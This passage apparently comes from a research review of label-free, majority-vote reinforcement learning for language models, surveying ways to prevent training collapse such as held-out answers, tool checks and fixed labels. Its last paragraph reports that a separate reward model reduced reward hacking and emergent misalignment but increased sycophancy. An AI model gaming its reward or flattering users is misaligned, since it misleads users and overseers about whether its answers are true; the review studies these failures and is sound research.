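None of the successful methods relied on agreement alone. The models had all learned from text people wrote about the world, so their answers had some credibility before anyone compared them, much as C. I. Lewis required of witnesses. Majority rewards also worked best in mathematics, where the models already had useful skills and many of their errors were probably unrelated.

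Some methods for preventing collapse use information from outside the model. Shafayat and colleagues kept correct answers for 1% of the hard problems and stopped training when performance on those problems peaked. This preserved most of the gains on other tests. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

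Other methods limit how far a model can drift from what it learned earlier. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels, so that the model couldn't change the labels by changing its answers. Training was more stable and the results were about as good. They also trained on only the easiest third of the hard problems, which delayed the collapse even when they identified the easy problems by how often the original model's answers agreed, without using correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes later safeguards of this kind but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

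An outside judge can also share the model's fault. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose replies, reward hacking and emergent misalignment again fell while sycophancy rose. The reward model may have learned to reward agreement from the preferences of people who like to be agreed with, so a high score from it is poor evidence that a sycophantic answer is true.
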